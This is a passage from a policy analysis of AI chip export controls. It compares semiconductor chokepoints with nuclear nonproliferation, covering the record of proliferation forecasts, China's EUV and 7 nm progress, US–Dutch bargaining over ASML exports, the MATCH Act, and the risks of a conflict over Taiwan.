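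The Netherlands has been slower. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) quotes a China watcher who called the Shenzhen project a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. The Dutch defence ministry told Reuters that it was developing rules to make "knowledge institutions" screen people before giving them access to sensitive technology. Such screening might keep out a spy, but many of the engineers in Shenzhen had worked legitimately at ASML for years before they left.

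Companies can also sue, with limited results. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. Reuters, citing court documents, reported that the engineer declared bankruptcy and still works in Beijing with the Chinese government's backing. European privacy laws also limit ASML's ability to track former employees.

Nuclear suppliers have also had difficulty containing the know-how that people carry. The United States ran several programmes to keep former Soviet weapons scientists from selling their skills, yet Dennis notes that one of the scientists appears to have worked for Iran.

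### How many people, and from how many firms?

Chip projects need far more people than centrifuge projects, and they need them from more companies.

| Task | People | Know-how needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype of a basic centrifuge | 10–20 engineers | Published reports can be enough |
| Centrifuge plant for one bomb a year | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians | Published reports can be enough |
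| SMIC's progress from 28 nm to 7 nm | More than 2,000 engineers | That of one leading chipmaker |
| China's EUV project | Thousands of engineers | At least that of ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf |

The comparison understates the workforce needed to build a weapon by the centrifuge route, because the first two figures cover only enrichment. Iraq employed about 27,000 people on all its nuclear weapons work, though much of that was for calutrons. The figure for China's EUV project includes engineers at companies and institutes across the country, and Liang supplied the SMIC figure himself. Still, the gap would remain even if the figures were off by several times.

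One person can carry less of the know-how when it is spread across many firms. A few scientists could take the principles of a whole centrifuge out of the Soviet Union, but nobody at ASML could do the same for an EUV machine, which draws on many separate fields, as EMSNow's *China's Chips Manhattan Project And The Semiconductor Skills Race* points out. To copy the full chain for a frontier AI chip, a state would need the know-how of at least seven firms: ASML, Zeiss, Trumpf, Tokyo Electron, Lasertec, a foundry that also packages chips, and an HBM maker. China already has some of this know-how, especially in packaging, but it would have to recruit or train specialists for every piece it lacks.

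Know-how also loses value faster in chipmaking than in enrichment. A centrifuge design from the 1950s can still produce weapon-grade uranium. When Liang left TSMC in 2009, its most advanced production process was 40 nm, so he can't have brought SMIC a finished TSMC recipe for 7 nm. He was probably valuable because he knew how to develop a new process. That skill stays useful longer than any recipe, but only to a company with a large team and the right machines. Similarly, the engineers in Shenzhen know ASML's machines only as they were when they left.

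## How well have experts forecast when denied states would succeed?

Estimating how long a chokepoint will last means forecasting what a denied state can do. Experts have made such forecasts since 1945 and have often been wrong by years, in both directions. They expected the Soviet bomb later than it came, then overestimated how many other states would build one. The record for chips is shorter, and most of the important forecasts cannot be judged yet.

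Scoring a forecast requires a date and a milestone that outsiders can check. Chip forecasts often lack a clear milestone, because success can mean at least three things: a working laboratory prototype, a first product on sale, or volume production at a competitive yield. These can be many years apart. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that the first commercially available chips followed in 2019.

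### The first Soviet bomb

In October 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates, which soon became part of the new CIA, expected the Soviet Union to produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) recounts that its analysts revisited the question regularly, and that their estimates became more precise but less accurate. By December 1947 they doubted that a bomb was possible before 1953. In July 1948 they gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as the earliest, which the *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* called only "remotely possible". They repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

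British intelligence did better with a forecast of January 1951. Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviets would need 20 years, and President Truman thought they would never match the American achievement, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*.

The CIA's main mistake was to conclude that a chokepoint, the supply of uranium ore, would hold back the Soviet programme. The United States had nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, and it worked with Britain to control sources abroad. Ore from Soviet mines contained as little as 1–2% uranium. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment for processing uranium. But analysts took their figures for Soviet reserves from prewar geological surveys, and by 1946 Soviet miners were already working usable deposits in the Urals.

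The analysts had evidence that should have changed their minds. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3–5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use outside nuclear work, where it helps extract uranium metal from ore. Shipping documents showed that some of it was going to a Soviet uranium plant. Each month's shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal.

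In June 1947 analysts acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors, but they dismissed the idea because they believed Soviet ore reserves could not support a project of that size. In the same report, they gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb, assuming Soviet progress matched the American pace. This was their most accurate estimate, and it was four months too late.

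Steury adds that the analysts based their timetable on the American programme without allowing for what the Soviets gained from espionage, published information, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb would work. The office also gave the nuclear question little attention, and none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote from 1946 to 1949 was devoted to it.

### Kennedy's warning in 1963

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy told reporters he feared there would be ten by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 "unless we are successful" (Medford Mail Tribune, 1963). He also thought a future president might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers.

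People often quote the highest number in a forecast and leave out the condition attached to it. For example, the introduction to Squassoni (2021), in *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation*, describes Kennedy as warning of up to 25 new nuclear states within a decade. His figure of 25 was a total that included the four existing nuclear states.

Even the lower numbers proved far too high. There were six nuclear powers in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975, counting India after its 1974 test. There are nine today. But Kennedy was arguing for a policy, and governments then adopted much of it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and according to Squassoni, most observers think it played the pivotal role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If they are right, Kennedy's warning was a more accurate forecast of a world without the treaty than the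 outcome suggests, though nobody can test that.

A Defense Department memo from February 1963 predicted eight more nuclear states, for a total of 12. Its forecast was more accurate than Kennedy's, perhaps because it listed reasons a state that could build a bomb might decide not to, such as cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions and moral pressure.

Kennedy's pessimism was typical. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of forecasts and found that most were too pessimistic. Nuclear weapons consistently spread more slowly than most experts expected, and independent experts overestimated the spread more than intelligence agencies did.

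### Ability and intent

The Soviet forecast was wrong about ability, since nobody doubted that Stalin wanted a bomb. Kennedy's numbers were too high mainly because many states that could have built a bomb chose not to. A forecaster has to judge both ability and intent, and can still get the date right if errors in the two cancel out.

India's case shows how hard it is to judge intent. In *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, Alex Bollfrass, a researcher on nuclear intelligence, compared American, British and West German assessments with what India did. In 1965 British intelligence thought India could test a device 12 to 18 months after deciding to. India formally restarted work on nuclear devices in 1972 and tested one in May 1974, so the estimate was only somewhat too short. In 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. This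 was correct but hardly useful, because India tested a device five years and four months after the prediction.

In another report that year, the British promised at least six months' warning of an Indian test, unless it was a simple demonstration. They gave no warning before India's 1974 test. But in December 1973, five months before it, they had accurately written that India was well placed to make a simple device and might do so under the label of peaceful explosives.

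Forecasters have more often been right about Iran's ability to make a bomb than about whether it would make one. Benjamin Netanyahu, then a member of the Israeli parliament, said in 1992 that Iran would be able to produce a nuclear weapon on its own within three to five years. A decade later, Iran was still building its first large enrichment plant. American intelligence agencies did much better in November 2007, when they judged that Iran would probably be able to make enough HEU for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. By 2013, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The 2007 estimate also concluded that Iran had stopped its weapon work in 2003, so it did not predict a bomb by any date.

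In 2025, analysts estimated that Iran's breakout time was about a week. Nobody can check the accuracy of those estimates, because Iran is not known to have decided to enrich to weapon grade before the attacks.

American analysts made opposite mistakes about Iraq. Vice President Dick Cheney recalled in 2002 that before the 1991 war they had told him Iraq was five to ten years from a bomb, when it could have had one within a year. He was making the case for another war, so he had reason to stress the danger of underestimating Iraq. Five to ten years was a reasonable forecast if, as was later estimated, the calutron plant at Tarmiya would have made 10–15 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year from the mid-1990s. But the analysts had missed the calutrons altogether, so they would have been right largely by luck. Iraq's crash programme to use its safeguarded HEU might have produced a bomb sooner.

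In October 2002 American intelligence judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. After the invasion, inspectors found no active programme. The journalist Gareth Porter, a critic of American intelligence on Iran, blames a policy climate in which people assumed Iraq had such a programme. Official inquiries also faulted the analysts' assumptions.

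North Korea proved sceptics of its enrichment programme wrong. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that the country was building a centrifuge plant that might be fully operational by the middle of the decade. In 2010 Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, doubted that North Korea had a developed enrichment programme, according to *Weapons grade*, a University of Chicago magazine profile by Koch. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon. The CIA was right that the programme existed, though its date for the plant may have been several years too early.

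In 2013 Kemp told MIT News that American policymakers had assumed North Korea could not organise its own advanced engineering research. Intelligence agencies therefore relied largely on counting its imports, a method that misses centrifuges made domestically. CIA analysts made a similar mistake in the 1940s, when they based their estimates of Soviet output on the inputs they thought the country lacked.

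| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie Groves | About 1945 | First Soviet bomb | About 1965 | August 1949 | 16 years too late |
| CIA | July 1948 | First Soviet bomb | Mid-1953 most probable | August 1949 | Nearly 4 years too late |
| British intelligence | Late 1940s | First Soviet bomb | January 1951 | August 1949 | 16 months too late |
| John F. Kennedy | March 1963 | Number of nuclear powers | 10 by 1970, 15–20 by 1975, unless policy succeeded | 6, then 7 | 4 too many, then 8–13 |
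| British intelligence | 1969 | Indian nuclear capability | Not within five years | Test in May 1974 | Correct by four months |
| American analysts | Before 1991 | Iraqi bomb | Five to ten years away | War ended the programme | No score possible |
| Benjamin Netanyahu | 1992 | Iran able to make a bomb | 1995–97 | Enough enrichment capacity by 2013 | More than ten years too early |
| American intelligence | October 2002 | Iraqi bomb | Within the decade | No active programme | Wrong premise |
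| CIA | November 2002 | North Korean centrifuge plant in full operation | As early as about 2005 | North Korea showed a plant in 2010 | Up to five years too early |
| American intelligence | November 2007 | Iran able to make HEU for one bomb | 2010–15 | By 2013 | None |

These are famous forecasts, and many are famous because they failed. They show how forecasters go wrong but not how often.

### Do analysts usually overestimate?

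Researchers who have counted more systematically disagree. According to Koch, Montgomery compared American assessments of 16 suspected nuclear programmes, from Germany's in the 1940s to Iraq's in the 1990s, and found that the United States had overestimated nine, including those of Iran, Libya and North Korea. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a study Montgomery wrote with Adam Mount, reports that the United States overestimated some countries' progress and underestimated that of others. Montgomery thinks existing policy often distorted the analysis, because warnings about North Korea became more ominous as relations worsened.

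Bollfrass reached almost the opposite conclusion in Good Authority in 2018. He calculated that American and British estimates had been correct well over 90% of the time, and that among the errors since the 1960s, underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates.

The two researchers' results probably differ partly because they counted different things. Montgomery counted countries that someone already suspected, which likely included false alarms. Bollfrass counted individual estimates, many of which may have been easy, such as correctly reporting year after year that a state had no weapon programme. Montgomery also made his tally before North Korea showed its plant, which weakens one of his nine cases.

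A third count covers only intent. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021), by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, draws on nearly 200 American assessments made between 1957 and 1966. Close to 80% of those that could be tested were correct. Accuracy rose from very poor in the late 1950s to high in the 1960s, which Miller credits to analysts learning from their early failures.

None of this supports a simple correction, such as adding five years to every forecast. Bollfrass found that analysts did worse on large, complex programmes and on those that imported a lot, and better where IAEA inspections were strict. China's chip industry is very large, imports much of its equipment and has no such inspections, so forecasts about it are likely to be less reliable than the average nuclear forecast.

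### SMIC's 7 nm chips

The most accurate chip forecast came from an insider, Liang Mong-song, who wrote in his 2020 resignation letter that SMIC had finished developing its 7 nm process and could begin trial production in April 2021. In July 2022 TechInsights identified a 7 nm SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine and reported that the product had been on sale for about a year. Liang's date was therefore right to within a few months, although he had an interest in advertising his own success.

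American officials seem to have expected less progress. The October 2022 controls set a threshold of 16 or 14 nm for logic chips to keep Chinese fabs from advancing beyond it, but SMIC had already passed it. Even so, many people in Washington were surprised in August 2023, when Huawei released a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC.

The following month, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress that the government had no evidence China could make 7 nm chips "at scale". Her statement may have been true, but it shifted the discussion from making a first product to producing in volume. By early 2026 SMIC was probably producing enough for Huawei's newest AI chips, though yields were still poor.

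Other forecasters have been too optimistic about how much China would produce. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected SMIC's advanced capacity to reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. A few months later, Nikkei's sources put China's output below 20,000. If they were right, the forecast was more than twice the actual capacity, unless much of that capacity was idle. The 2024 report that CXMT was mass-producing HBM was also premature. In these few cases, Chinese companies produced a first chip sooner than American officials seem to have expected, then increased output more slowly than optimists expected.

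### The Shenzhen EUV prototype

In April 2025 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. In December, Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. If Fouquet meant a machine that can generate EUV light, he was already wrong when he spoke. His forecast is still open if he meant a machine that can compete with ASML's, but it may never be possible to score because he didn't say how many years China would need.

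The prototype generates EUV light but had not made working chips by the time of the report. After failing to match the size of ASML's machine, the team built a much larger one to get more power, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor. An institute in Changchun brought the light into the machine's optical system, but the optics still need considerable refinement. The government aims to produce working chips on the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

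All this comes from a few anonymous people, but it is plausible, partly because they admit that the machine is crude and give a later date than the official one. A former ASML engineer now at SemiAnalysis told Reuters that an EUV machine is "technically feasible" for China and that the only question is when. He thinks China has made meaningful progress if its light source is powerful and reliable enough and does not produce too much contamination.

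A second machine might be almost as hard to build as the first, judging by where the parts come from. According to Reuters, the team salvages components from older ASML machines, buys others second-hand through intermediaries, and uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Those sources can be enough for one prototype, but a fab needs many identical machines with a steady supply of spare parts, and the project aims to make them entirely in China.

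ASML did not ship a machine for high-volume manufacturing until 2018, ten years after AMD and IBM used one of its research machines to print one layer of a working test chip. If China makes its first working chip on the prototype in 2030 and then moves twice as fast as ASML did, it will have a production machine in about 2035.

### How the milestone changes in retelling

Reuters specified that the milestone was working chips made on the prototype. Other outlets changed the milestone when they repeated the story, often without seeming to notice.

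The Korea Herald described 2028 as China's target for mass production, a much harder goal, and quoted experts who thought it unrealistic. Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University, accepted that China could demonstrate a single EUV system but considered a machine for high-volume manufacturing unlikely "within the next decade". The article's opening sentence, however, reports that experts doubt mass production "within this decade", so it is unclear whether the forecast runs to 2030 or to about 2036. Ahn's view is compatible with the official Chinese goal, because a prototype could make a few working chips in 2028 even if high-volume manufacturing were still a decade away.

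Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, changed the meaning in the other direction by reporting that Fouquet said China would need many years "to reach this stage", meaning a prototype. This turns a vague forecast about the technology into a clear mistake. NDTV Profit reported that the machine had not produced "commercially viable" advanced chips, which implies that it had produced some chips. Reuters' sources denied that it had.

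The Al Habtoor Research Centre went further and concluded that the prototype had disproved the assumption that a lack of EUV would keep China from getting past 7 nm. But the prototype has never printed a chip, so it is not evidence of what China can produce at any node. SMIC's work on 5 nm with older machines is a better reason to doubt the assumption.

Even Reuters compared forecasts for two different milestones when it noted that 2030 was years earlier than analysts had expected. Its sources gave 2030 as the date for the first working chips from a crude machine, while the analysts had estimated that China would need a decade to match the West on chips.

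### Langdao Silex's light source

In October 2026 the Chinese start-up Langdao Silex exhibited an EUV light source at a trade fair in Shanghai but did not switch it on. Alumni of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University founded the company in 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, the company claims more than 15 W of EUV output and over 100 hours of continuous operation, and expects to need another three to five years to commercialise the technology. Nobody outside the company has verified the output or operating time.

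Langdao's 15 W may not be comparable to the similar power of the sources in ASML's machines around 2011, because ASML measures power after the collector mirror and Langdao has not disclosed where it measures. Langdao uses a 1,000 W laser and claims to convert a little over 2% of that power into EUV light, which gives only slightly more than 20 W before any losses. These specifications suggest that it measures at the plasma. If so, the usable power would be considerably lower than 15 W.

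A short test can also be misleading. Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, reached 118 W in late 2014, but only for ten minutes, and ASML built its production machines around Cymer's source instead. Langdao's claim of 100 hours would be impressive for a prototype if confirmed, but its engineers acknowledge they still need more power and better long-term stability.

Tom's Hardware thinks the source could be useful for testing wafer coatings, inspecting masks and developing optics, but that its use will be limited to development tools for the next three to five years. Langdao's timetable covers only the light source, and a production machine would also need mirrors, stages and the work of integrating them. The company says 90% of the components are domestic but doesn't specify whether that is by number or by value.

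### Chinese immersion machines

Immersion DUV machines matter sooner because Chinese fabs already depend on them for 7 nm chips and still get them from ASML. In 2020 Chinese media expected Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the country's main lithography company, to deliver an immersion machine suitable for 28 nm chips within about two years. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from another Shanghai company, Yuliangsheng. The 2020 forecasts were therefore at least three years too early if the milestone is a machine in routine production.

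Immersion lithography is easier to develop than EUV. It uses lenses and an established type of laser, and Chinese engineers have had ASML's machines in their own fabs to study for years. If domestic immersion machines are still late, a forecast that EUV will arrive on time needs strong evidence.

### Forecasts that are still open

| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast | When to score it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
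| Christophe Fouquet, ASML | April 2025 | EUV technology in China | "Many, many years" | No date |
| Chinese government, according to Reuters' sources | By December 2025 | Working chips on the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 | End of 2028 |
| People close to the project | December 2025 | Working chips on the Shenzhen prototype | 2030 | End of 2030 |
| Ahn Jin-ho | 2026 | Chinese EUV machine for high-volume manufacturing | Unlikely within the next decade | About 2036 |
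| Langdao Silex | October 2026 | Commercial EUV light source | Three to five years | 2029–31 |

Even a forecast that gives a date can be hard to check. "Working chips" could mean one test circuit or a processor that a customer would buy, and the people running a secret project may not announce either. A useful test of a production machine would specify how many wafers the machine must process in a day, what share of the chips must work and how long the machine must run between repairs.

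Many of these forecasters also have a stake in the answer. Langdao needs investors and customers, and Chinese officials may set an ambitious target to make engineers work faster. An American official who defends export controls has a reason to play down a Chinese chip, while a critic has a reason to treat it as proof that the controls failed. The executive director of the Korea Semiconductor Industry Association told The Korea Herald that a Chinese EUV machine "won't happen overnight", but the association represents companies that would compete with chips made on it.

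ASML has reasons both to overstate and to understate how far away a Chinese competitor is. A distant competitor reassures investors, but ASML also loses sales to export controls and has warned governments that the controls encourage China to build its own machines. Fouquet probably knows more about the difficulty of EUV than any outside analyst, so his judgement deserves weight despite these interests. His forecast would be more useful if it included a number and a milestone.

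## Who holds the chokepoints, and can they be relied on?

Forecasts of how long a denied state will need to develop its own supply usually assume that suppliers will keep refusing to sell to it. Whether suppliers do so depends on who they are and what they gain by refusing. Nuclear powers led the refusal to sell fissile material because they wanted no more rivals. The United States presses hardest to deny sales of advanced chips, but many of the essential machines and factories belong to companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan.

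### Why nuclear suppliers refused

After India's 1974 nuclear test, seven countries began coordinating their nuclear exports in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Four of them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France) had nuclear weapons, and every new nuclear state would have reduced their advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore worked together on export rules despite their Cold War rivalry.

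The other three founders, Canada, West Germany and Japan, had no bomb. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology along with power reactors, despite American objections. Even France, which had the bomb, signed contracts for reprocessing plants in South Korea and Pakistan, and it took American pressure to end both deals. The United States had to pressure its allies in the 1970s too, although they had more reason to agree with it about nuclear exports than they now do about chips.

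Urenco is the main example of states without nuclear weapons holding enrichment technology. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities own the rest. Under a 1970 treaty, the British, Dutch and German governments jointly supervise Urenco and must all agree before it shares its technology with another country. ASML, by contrast, has private shareholders, and a single European government licenses its exports.

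Japan also has enrichment and reprocessing technology, but it relies on the United States for defence and reprocesses American-supplied fuel under an agreement with Washington.

### Who loses by refusing to sell chip technology?

The allies that control key steps in chipmaking have less to fear from China than the United States does, and they often have more trade at stake. Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, point out that the Netherlands faces no direct threat from China. South Korea and Taiwan are close to China but worry about provoking it. Japan, which has a territorial dispute with China, comes closest to the American view. China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

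China provided 29.1% of ASML's net sales in 2025, and the company expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026, according to Arthur Zhang (2026) in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. American companies also lose sales under export curbs. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, an opinion piece, notes that Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML.

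### The Dutch decision on EUV

In 2018 SMIC ordered an EUV machine, and the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to export it. American officials looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The rule they considered covered foreign goods bound for China only if American parts made up more than 25% of the value, and ASML's machine was below that threshold, according to a Reuters report from January 2020. So they lobbied the Dutch government, and in July 2019 White House officials gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. ASML's licence had just expired, and the government did not renew it.

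The Netherlands already had a legal basis for refusing, because EUV machines were on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Immersion DUV machines were harder to restrict because they were not on the list and ASML was selling many of them to China.

### Bargaining over older machines

Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* reconstructs the next round from interviews with former American and Dutch officials. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers first, a step one American official publicly called a "down payment" on allied cooperation. The American and Dutch governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023. The rules that followed distinguished between immersion machines by overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine aligns a new pattern with the one below it.

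| Date | Government | Step | ASML machines affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Requires licences for immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or less | NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i |
| October 2023 | United States | Claims control over machines with an overlay of 1.50 to 2.4 nm if a fab will use them for advanced chips | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | Requires its own licences for the second group | NXT:1970i and 1980i |
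| December 2024 | United States | Extends its rule on foreign products made with American technology | Machines re-exported from third countries |

The October 2023 rule lowered the threshold for American content in these machines from 25% to zero, which removed the obstacle American officials had met in 2018. The Dutch regained control over their own licensing when they adopted the same limits in 2024.

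Chinese companies used the time between steps in the export controls to buy machines. The Dutch government issued licences in September 2023 that let ASML keep shipping the better models until January. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October and 16 in November. China's share of its sales doubled from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. American officials complained, and the Dutch revoked licences for two of the models in January 2024. Hindustan Times cites an estimate that Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Most lithography machines stay in use for decades, so these purchases will weaken the controls long after the governments reached agreement.

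### Did ASML give the Netherlands leverage?

Dylan concludes that it gave the Dutch very little. The former American officials he interviewed gave several reasons for not imposing controls on ASML sooner, chiefly the value of good relations with allies, but none mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation. One described the American rule on foreign products as a "pistol on the table". Officials may exaggerate afterward how much they controlled events, but the sequence of rules supports their account. The Dutch won time and some influence over how the controls worked, but eventually accepted restrictions they would not have adopted so early on their own.

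The American advantage comes from what is inside ASML's machines. Cymer makes the EUV light source in San Diego, ASML holds its EUV licence from the US Department of Energy, and the machines contain chips designed with American software. If the Netherlands stopped EUV deliveries, it would hurt American chipmakers but could destroy ASML, its own most valuable company. In Dylan's view, a smaller power gains leverage from a chokepoint only if a cut-off would hurt the larger power more and the smaller one could withstand the response.

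That advantage could shrink if foreign companies replaced American parts. Lind and Mastanduno cite the satellite industry, where American firms' share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005 as strict export rules encouraged buyers to avoid American components. Replacing American parts would be much harder for ASML, because it would have to build a new supply chain for its light source. It might more easily replace them in immersion machines, the machines now in dispute.

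### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would replace this slow bargaining with a deadline. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban sales of immersion DUV machines anywhere in China. It would also restrict parts and technical support for every facility belonging to SMIC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory maker YMTC, including any future subsidiaries.

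Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. Arthur Zhang reports that the Senate version allows an extension of up to 90 days, for a maximum of about eight months. If an ally still refused, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to that country's equipment.

Servicing is the largest remaining gap between American and allied rules. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that American toolmakers may not maintain machines in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, while ASML and Tokyo Electron still may. The original bill would have stopped them. The version that congressional negotiators accepted instead requires companies to get American permission to service restricted tools, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. If the Commerce Department refuses nearly all applications,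 the result will be much the same as a ban, but a president who wants a trade deal with Beijing could tell it to approve them.

In early December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. The act is not yet law, but it now has a good chance of becoming law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

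The Dutch government accepts that it should control sensitive exports but objects to Washington deciding for it. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, warned parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He has also asked other EU countries to prepare a common response. Mediafax's Romanian news report *O lege americană privind exporturile către China provoacă tensiuni cu UE* says they agreed that a common response was important but have not decided what it would be. The Netherlands would have a stronger position as part of the EU than it had alone in 2023.

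### Would a ban help Chinese toolmakers?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that restricting sales would push Chinese companies to develop their own machines faster. ASML has an interest in this argument, but the reasoning is sound. A Chinese fab that can buy an ASML machine has little reason to use a worse domestic one, and a toolmaker needs customers to find the faults in its early models. The broker Bernstein, cited by Hindustan Times, estimates that local suppliers' share of Chinese spending on chipmaking tools rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

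The figure doesn't show how much of that growth the controls caused, because China was already spending heavily on domestic equipment before 2022. Demand alone also hasn't solved the hardest problems, and Chinese immersion machines are still years behind schedule. A ban would probably get China a usable immersion machine sooner but leave its fabs with less capacity until then.

Servicing restrictions carry a different risk. A pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted by Hindustan Times expects that if ASML had to leave, a Chinese lithography company would hire ASML's local staff and take its machines apart.

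### What allied governments can legally do

Allies often lack the legal tools that Washington uses, according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*. But most can restrict a type of product even if no international group has listed it. The Netherlands did so in 2023 under an EU provision on public security, and Japan used a 1949 trade law to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment.

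Allies have much less power than the United States to control sales to particular customers and for particular uses. The United States keeps a list of companies and can require a licence for almost anything sold to them. The EU has no such list and has to use sanctions law instead. Japan's list covers companies involved with weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Taiwan became an exception in June 2025, when it added Huawei and SMIC to its own list.

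This is partly because governments built most of these laws to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. An allied official who learns that an ordinary vacuum pump is going to a secret enrichment plant can usually stop it because of its intended use, even if no control list mentions pumps, but may have no power to stop the same pump going to an advanced chip fab. Nuclear controls therefore cover unexpected purchases much better than chip controls do.

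International agreement could fill the gap, but the Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block additions to the control list. Adding an item can take up to three years, according to CSIS. CSIS considers legal limits only part of the explanation, since allies have not used all the powers they have. South Korea, for instance, has largely left compliance with American rules to its companies.

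### What a war over Taiwan would do

An attack on Taiwan or a blockade of the island could stop most of the world's production of advanced AI chips. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy. Natural gas generates over 40% of its electricity, and its gas reserves would last about two weeks. Fabs also need regular deliveries of chemicals and spare parts, so a blockade could shut them down even if they were undamaged.

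China would probably not gain a working chip industry by capturing TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable the EUV machines remotely, and nobody could run the fabs for long without foreign parts and TSMC's engineers. But China could gain relative to its rivals. Most of Nvidia's production depends on Taiwan, while SMIC's fabs are on the mainland. If TSMC's Taiwanese plants stopped, American companies would lose most of their supply of new chips, and Huawei's small output would matter much more. A war would also hurt China by cutting off many of the foreign parts and materials its own fabs need.

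New plants outside Taiwan reduce the danger only partly. TSMC began volume production in Arizona at the end of 2024 on a 4 nm process, and it expects about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and beyond to be there eventually. It has so far sent AI processors made in Arizona back to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade could leave American-made dies unfinished until the planned packaging plants open. TSMC's first fab in Japan makes chips at 12 nm and older nodes, though the company plans to make 3 nm chips at a second. A blockade would also affect memory, because SK Hynix buys the base dies for its HBM4 stacks from TSMC.

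No comparable event could remove the nuclear chokepoint. The large enrichment plants are in Russia, western Europe, China and the United States. A war that closed some of them would leave the others running, and it wouldn't give a new state the ability to enrich uranium.

### Chinese counter-controls

China can withhold materials that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. It produces most of the world's rare earth magnets and nearly all newly refined gallium, which is used in radar and power chips. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its rules on immersion lithography machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. In December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls, China banned sales of both metals to the United States. In November 2025 it suspended the ban for a year.

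This pressure has worked at least once. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and of chip design software to China, then reversed both decisions by August. Lind and Mastanduno note reports that China relaxed its mineral controls in return. American officials evidently took Chinese retaliation seriously, though they had not worried about Dutch retaliation in 2023.

The Netherlands has faced such pressure. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Guangdong. Carmakers in several countries began to run short of parts, and the Dutch government suspended its intervention in November.

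China has also copied American methods. In October 2025 it announced that some foreign products would need Chinese permission if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value, though it suspended the rule the next month. China now has broader legal powers over exports than most American allies have, according to CSIS.

Gallium is probably a less durable chokepoint than EUV. It is a by-product of refining aluminium, and other countries largely gave up making it because China was cheaper. They could start again within a few years if they paid for it. Some rare earths will take longer to replace, since China leads in chemical processing as well as mining. But a delay of two or three years may be enough to force a concession from a government facing an immediate shortage.

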